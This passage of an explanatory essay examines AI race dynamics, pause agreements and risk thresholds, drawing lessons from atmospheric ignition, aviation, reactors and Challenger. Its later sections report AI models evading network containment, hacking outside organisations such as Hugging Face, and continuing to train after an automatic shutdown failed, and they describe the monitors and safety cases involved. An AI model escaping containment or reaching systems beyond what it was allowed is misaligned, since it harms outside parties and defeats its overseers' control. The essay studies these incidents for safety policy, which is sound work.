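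The curse can also affect attempts to stop. If a treaty needs every country's signature, the country with the lowest opinion of it decides. A pause that all developers must join can therefore fail because one developer sincerely misjudges it.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced both this problem and the fear of a rival. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium might cause an enormous explosion, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues about the idea. According to Bostrom et al., this started the British bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. In the formula for the careful actor, believing that a rival's launch rate is 20% a year when it is actually 2% raises the threshold from about 6% to 20%.

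### What do people do in a simulated race?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play competing developers. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100, and tied players split it.

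A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, and a player's actual chance was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. Someone who always chose Unsafe against an opponent who always chose Safe could expect about 109 points with the 10% maximum and about 12 with the 90% maximum. Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each.

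The researchers had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. Participants often chose Unsafe even at 90%. A separate measure of people's willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either.

The findings in the paper's title come from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 people. In comparable situations, players had nearly twice the odds of choosing Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later. The evidence about falling behind is weaker: being a step ahead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter when both players had just chosen Safe. This effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and it disappeared among players who had just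 chosen Unsafe.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game, and also a version with three to five players. They first checked whether the models understood the game. Some could recall the rules well but couldn't reliably keep track of the race or calculate expected payoffs. Switching to an equivalent description of the game could also change a model's choices. Models that chose Unsafe about equally often could react quite differently to their opponents, and adding players had no consistent effect. Pham and colleagues limit their findings to the models, prompts and settings they tested.

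Neither experiment measures how often real companies would cut corners. A company has a board, regulators and customers, and it can negotiate with its rivals. More importantly, a setback in the game hurts only the player who took the risk, and a player who loses the race can't suffer one, but the danger that most worries people about AI would hit everyone. The experiment with people still gives some reason to think that a rival's recent behaviour can matter more than the size of the risk. This fits the theories in which restraint depends on what each side expects from the other.

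### How can a pause backfire?

A pause could remove the pressure to race, but Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause, or even a campaign for one, could do harm:

- The work continues in other countries, in secret, or in military programmes that are exempt from the pause and face less oversight.
- The campaign draws attention to the technology's strategic importance and intensifies competition between countries.
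- Some parties to an agreement cheat, or accusations of cheating lead to conflict.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so progress after the pause is sudden and more dangerous. In the extreme case, people can eventually run dangerous systems on ordinary home equipment.
- The pause comes too early and seems pointless, and people are less willing to pause again when it would help.
- Developers ignore the warnings and no catastrophe follows, which discredits those who gave them.
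- Badly designed rules add paperwork and slow down useful applications without reducing the danger.
- The world is exposed for longer to dangers that more advanced AI could have reduced.
- The pause causes a recession, and people become more pessimistic and more hostile to each other.
- Enforcing the pause requires a powerful system of control, which pushes the world towards totalitarianism.
- Some campaigners turn to extremism, or AI companies close ranks and push safety researchers aside.
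- A temporary pause becomes permanent.

Bostrom doesn't say how likely any of these are. He accepts that a failed campaign could still do some good, such as bringing more money into safety research. The first four are most worrying when only the careful developers stop. In the formula for the careful actor, a pause that moves work to a less careful rival raises *q*, *R* or both.

### When can rivals hold back?

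In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh begin with this exchange and ask when two such companies would stop (*Racing to Ruin*, 2026).

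In their model, each company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Developing the leading technology further carries a growing risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits, and the risk ends once both have stopped for good. If each can see at once when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the danger of another step outweighs the extra profit for a company whose rival has stopped. A company that stops there knows its rival will see this and prefer to stop too.

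That reasoning fails if news of a stop travels too slowly. A company that stops alone then falls behind for a long time without ending the danger, so both companies may race until disaster strikes. Trust also matters. If each company thinks the other is too likely to be the kind that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With more trust, stopping at once and racing forever are both possible, and with a great deal of trust, endless racing becomes very unlikely.

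Faster news doesn't always help. At middling levels of trust, a company that gets news faster may be tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, which can eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop immediately. Even faster news restores that equilibrium.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can slow down, pause and resume. Safety research advances at a steady speed, and a disaster is possible only while the leading company's technology is ahead of that research. Pacing means advancing no faster than safety research does.

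Suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a company's profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%, and safety research advances at half of full speed. Suppose also that the yearly chance of disaster is the same however far ahead of safety research the technology is. If both companies start level with safety research, the outcome depends on that chance:

| Yearly chance of disaster if they race | Stable outcomes | Reason |
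|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing | Racing together adds 5% a year to both companies' profits, which is more than the danger takes away |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing | Both prefer pacing, but slowing down alone loses 10% a year |
| Above 10% | Pacing | The danger is large enough to make slowing down worthwhile even if the rival races |

Here, a leader that slows down makes a disaster less likely, which contradicts the idea that danger never deters anyone. In Tan's model, by contrast, the rival would launch at once if the leader slowed down, and the danger would be the same.

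The companies count only their own profits, so a 4% yearly chance of disaster is low danger by their standards, even though it adds up to about one in three over ten years. If they also cared about harm to other people, they would pace at lower levels of danger. Even when danger is high, the leader may prefer to race on if it is so far ahead of safety research that waiting for the research to catch up would take too long.

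In the middle range, each company can hold the other to the safe speed by threatening to race forever if the other exceeds it. This is harder when companies keep their best models secret, because one can speed up and build a lead before anyone notices. In the example, if the yearly chance of disaster is 7% and companies discount profits at 15% a year, they can both keep to the safe speed despite a delay of up to 4.7 years between building a model and revealing it. If the chance of disaster is 5.5%, the limit is about one year. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that evaluators inside the companies could help sustain restraint.

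Inspection helps here because each company can see the other break away and respond. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' result that information is dangerous, since teams in their race learn who is ahead and then make one final choice.

### How long could an agreement last?

Inspection also has to be fast enough, and the time available can shrink during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one six months ahead of the other. At first, the follower makes most of its progress by learning from the leader. This gets harder as the gap closes, so if the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

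A leader that pauses alone therefore has at most a year before the follower overtakes it. In Gan's model, capping only the leader's monthly risk while the follower races lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the chance that one of the two countries will cause one.

If both countries pause, neither falls behind, but either could cheat. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, doubling every six months in the model, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster a country that cheats could catch up. The country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it cheated after one year, and 5.7 months if it cheated after two. The leader has to discover the cheating and restart within that time.

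Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats without being caught in time. If it is caught in time, both countries race and it gets 1.0. Cheating therefore has no advantage if the chance of being caught in time is at least about 32%, because the expected payoff is then no more than 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5. When there is less time to catch up with a cheater, inspectors have to find violations faster, which costs more. Each country gains 1.5 over racing from the agreement, so it won't pay more than that for inspections.

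| Conditions | How long the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also commit to the same safety research | 25.5 months |
| Inspections at half the price | 31.8 months |
| Inspections at twice the price | It can't start |

These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, and he acknowledges that he had no evidence to guide some of them. The example also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is decisive for the follower. In his figures, a follower that cheated from the first day of a three-year pause would get ahead, but the leader would still reach the final level of AI first after restarting. If only finishing first matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat. A 32% chance of detection is also a low standard, since a country that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three.

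How much a pause reduces the risk depends on what happens after it. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. A two-year pause by both lowers it to 7% if the first to finish then makes the world safe from the other's AI, but only to 79% if the second country carries on and its AI is still dangerous.

Past agreements suggest that rivals can sometimes show this kind of restraint. Gan points to the treaties limiting American and Soviet nuclear arms and to the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, all of which had terms the parties could check. Freezing the supply of AI chips as well would stop the response time in his model from shrinking. Without such a freeze, the task gets harder every month, and the AI Futures Project's plan for the United States and China calls for a five-year pause.

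## How have people in charge of dangerous projects decided the risk was low enough?

Rivals who agree to hold back still have to decide when it is safe to continue. People in charge of other dangerous projects have faced the same decision, usually while someone was pressing them to hurry.

### Could an atomic bomb set fire to the air?

In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of physicists at Berkeley to work out how an atomic bomb might function. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. This would release more heat and make the neighbouring air fuse too, until the whole atmosphere had burned. There was a similar worry about the hydrogen in the oceans.

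Oppenheimer took the question of whether an atomic bomb could explode the air or the sea to Arthur Compton, who ran the project's research in Chicago. In his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, Compton wrote that it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. The two men agreed that nobody should make the bomb without first firmly concluding that this couldn't happen. Hans Bethe checked Teller's figures and soon found unjustified assumptions in them.

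The best-known account of the calculation is a Los Alamos report numbered LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It dates from August 1946, thirteen months after the first test, although the physicists had settled the question to their own satisfaction before the test. The argument runs like this:

1. Suppose a bomb has heated some air to a given temperature.
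2. Work out how fast the nitrogen would release energy by fusing, on deliberately extravagant assumptions about how readily it reacts.
3. Work out how fast the hot air would lose energy as radiation.
4. Divide the losses by the gains. If the result is above 1 at every temperature, the fire goes out.

This ratio, the "safety factor", fell as the temperature rose, to a low of about 1.6 at roughly a hundred billion degrees. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature, and even if one had, another process would have carried away more energy. The three physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

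The chance of disaster depended on how likely the physicists were to have made a mistake big enough to eliminate the safety margin. LA-602 doesn't estimate that likelihood, so the probability of disaster can't be worked out from the safety factor of 1.6 alone.

A famous figure for acceptable risk comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 interview with Compton for *The American Weekly*. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance came out slightly lower. Bethe rejected the story in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1976, saying the physicists had found ignition impossible. It is hard to see how calculations like those in LA-602 could have produced such a figure. Compton may have been putting a number on his own confidence, or Buck may have misunderstood him.

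If Compton did set that limit, it was loose. With about 2.3 billion people alive then, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is about 7,000 expected deaths. Kent's limit for colliders is billions of times stricter.

A few scientists and officials made the decision in secret, although everyone on Earth bore the risk. In 1942 they feared that delay would let Germany build the bomb first. By the day of the test, 16 July 1945, Germany had surrendered, but delay would have meant a longer war with Japan and a weaker American position at the Potsdam conference, which opened the next day.

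### Where does one in a billion come from?

American and European civil aviation regulators require any catastrophic failure, typically one that destroys the aircraft and kills most people on board, to be "extremely improbable". Their guidance defines this as a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour.

According to the European guidance, past airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, so they allowed at most one serious accident from system failures per ten million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which limited each to one per billion flight hours. The guidance describes the figure of a hundred as arbitrary.

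The target of one in a billion applies to each type of failure separately. Suppose a thousand airliners each fly 60,000 hours before retirement. A type of failure that just meets the target has about a 6% chance of ever destroying one of them. If each aircraft has a hundred such types of failure, we should expect to lose about six aircraft.

Nobody could test an aircraft for long enough to confirm a failure rate of one in a billion, as Butler and Finelli showed for software. Manufacturers instead measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how often those failures would combine. The calculated rate is far too low if the parts tend to fail together, as separately written programs do. Regulators therefore forbid designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. For software, manufacturers have to follow a strict development process instead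 of calculating a failure rate.

The target also applies only to failures that the manufacturer has classed as catastrophic. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down if one sensor gave a false reading. Boeing classed that failure as less severe because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and American regulators then grounded the aircraft for twenty months.

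Airline passengers and crew bear most of the risk, and they have chosen to fly. A public regulator decides whether the risk is low enough, using the manufacturer's analysis. Stricter safety targets make aircraft heavier, more expensive and slower to deliver. If fares rise enough, some travellers will drive instead, which is more dangerous.

### Core damage

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its 1986 safety goals on the risks people already face. Under these goals, a nuclear power station should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. Accidents killed about one American in 2,000 each year, so the first goal allows an added risk of about one in two million a year.

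Estimating how many nearby residents an accident would kill is difficult, so regulators also use targets for earlier stages of an accident. Core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and is no longer intact, should happen no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years. A large release of radioactivity before people nearby can leave should happen no more than once in 100,000 reactor-years.

To estimate these rates, analysts follow each possible accident step by step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a power station loses its outside electricity once in twenty years. Its emergency generators then have a one-in-1,000 chance of all failing, and there is a one-in-ten chance that nobody restores power before the fuel overheats. This sequence would damage the core once in 200,000 years. The analysts add up the rates for all the sequences they can think of.

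The multiplication understates the risk if one event causes several of the failures. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside electricity and the tsunami it caused flooded the generators. Three reactors melted down. Including Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, at least five cores have been damaged in the world's roughly 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. This rate is two and a half times the American target, though the comparison is rough because the reactors had different designs and regulators.

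A nuclear power station doesn't automatically have to close if its estimated risk exceeds the targets. American law requires "adequate protection" whatever it costs. Beyond that level, the regulator generally has to show that upgrading an existing station would improve safety substantially and justify the cost. Extra caution can also do harm, because a country that waits longer for a reactor may burn more coal in the meantime.

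It would be a mistake to rank these figures by size, since they count different harms over different units of exposure.

| Figure | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| One type of airliner failure | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| All failures of an airliner's systems | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in 10 million per flight hour |
| Core damage | Damaged fuel, perhaps with no deaths | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
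| Compton's disputed limit | Destruction of the Earth | 3 in a million, once |
| AI Futures Project's proposed cap | Existential catastrophe | 1% per company per month |

Converting the units doesn't solve the problem. One in 10,000 per reactor-year is about one in 88 million per hour, which looks much worse than the first figure for airliners and much better than the second. But an hour of flying and an hour of generating electricity have different benefits, and core damage doesn't necessarily kill anyone. The accident at Three Mile Island, for example, caused no immediate deaths.

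### Challenger

A target can also be mistaken for an estimate. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after its launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven crew members died. Price recounts that NASA's managers told the commission of inquiry they aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. When the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked NASA's engineers, they put the risk at about one in 100.

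NASA lost Challenger on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. If the engineers' estimate of about one in 100 per flight was right, the chance of losing at least one shuttle by then was about 22%. If the managers' estimate of one in 100,000 was right, it was 0.025%. The 24 earlier successes could not have justified the managers' estimate, since by the 3/*n* rule they ruled out only risks above about 12% per flight. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

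The dispute over whether to launch that day was about rubber seals in the booster rockets, called O-rings, rather than either number. The seals worked less well in the cold, and engineers at Thiokol, the company responsible for them, had warned their managers about them six months earlier. The evening before the launch, with temperatures forecast to fall below freezing, Roger Boisjoly and four colleagues argued for hours that launching was too dangerous.

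Thiokol at first recommended delaying the Challenger launch. One NASA official said he was appalled, and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The crew and the senior NASA officials who gave final approval didn't know about the argument.

Price reads this as a failure to listen to the people who knew most. He argues that safety experts often say things others don't want to hear, and that anyone whose plans are threatened has a motive to dismiss the experts. He thinks institutions should be designed so that managers can't override experts on critical questions. He also sees the remark about April as an early version of the complaint that taking small risks seriously would mean forbidding everything.

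We know about this warning because it turned out to be right, and some warnings are wrong. But NASA didn't need to be sure that the engineers were right, because waiting for warmer weather would have done little harm. If the cold raised the risk from 1% to even 5%, a delay of a few days would have removed four percentage points of risk, which is more than most rounds of refinement achieve in that time.

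### OpenAI stops and starts again

In July 2026, an OpenAI research model taking an internal hacking test got around the controls keeping it off the internet and broke into systems belonging to another AI company, Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned run on hold.

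OpenAI said the new security work had been very costly and had delayed its research. Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Under the new rules, if an alarm suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The burden of proof therefore falls on those who want to continue, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to persuade NASA to stop.

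The arrangements failed on 20 September. An agent in training was meant to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network controls and sent a question to an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown didn't work, so training continued until a staff member intervened about two and a half hours later.

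OpenAI had a *safety case* for this training, a structured argument, based on evidence, that the danger was acceptable. The argument assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded, according to a company statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). In fact the model could reach the internet, and monitoring caught it doing so but didn't stop it.

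OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Before resuming, it required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to run further tests in which people or models try to break the defences. In a statement reported by Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model that had escaped, and planned a new run instead.

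These conditions are tasks with no probability attached, so it is fairly easy to tell when OpenAI has met them. But closing one gap doesn't show how many others remain, and OpenAI expected to have to pause again.

Eleven days is a short delay even if we count only people now alive. Suppose success would save them and the pause delays it by the same eleven days. At the 2.5% annual death rate Bostrom uses, about 0.075% of them would die during the pause, so the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about one in 1,300. At the actual death rate of about 0.8%, a reduction of one in 4,000 is enough. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hurry, and President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

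OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out the safeguards that followed. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes them in detail. Frontier models now train without an internet connection, behind several barriers that OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break. A central control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and the output also stops if the control system goes down.

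An OpenAI model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before its public release. Both reviews cover the model and its safeguards. An internal advisory group may check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Most of the people who judge the danger therefore belong to the organisation that wants to proceed, while outsiders such as Hugging Face bear much of the risk. Insiders also judged the danger at CERN, where Johnson notes that all five members of the collider's safety group came from the laboratory's theory division.

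OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings hard-to-predict behaviour, and it doubts that they can easily be as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors. An aircraft engineer can look up how often a valve has failed in service, but a new model has no such record. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which borrows from the aviation and nuclear industries, recommends doing the risk work before the final training run, when it is less of a burden.

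Anthropic said in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This assurance was not strong evidence of safety. By late September, Anthropic had admitted that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations, TechSpot reported.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a voluntary framework, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company can meet this threshold if it observes or expects a year with as much progress as two years would have brought at the earlier pace. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and likely that progress will speed up further.

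In August Anthropic reported a speed-up of less than twofold. METR, a nonprofit evaluator that had seen the private version of the report, calculated that the figures in it implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. In November, AP (2026) reported that METR had also found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

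On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain.

Relying on expectations makes sense for an early warning, because by the time tests show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened. Anthropic acknowledged that it noticed one such acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast, and Anthropic kept METR from publishing some of its forecasts, arguing that confidential details could speed up other developers.

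The threshold measures speed, so meeting it doesn't show how dangerous the models are. Anthropic has to do more once it meets the threshold, whereas an airliner's manufacturer can stop refining a system once it meets the target. Anthropic's plans include recording all critical development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and testing alignment more systematically. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

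None of this gives a probability of disaster, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has given his own estimate. In September he put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. He judged current models to be low-risk, which is consistent with that figure if most of the danger comes from later ones. His estimate is a personal judgement about the whole field, so it can't serve as a safety case for any particular model.

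A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, roughly a twelfth of what the AI Futures Project's cap would allow a single company. That 10% risk would mean 800 million expected deaths among people now alive. Aircraft manufacturers have to meet a limit that someone else sets, but AI developers have no agreed limit to compare such an estimate with.
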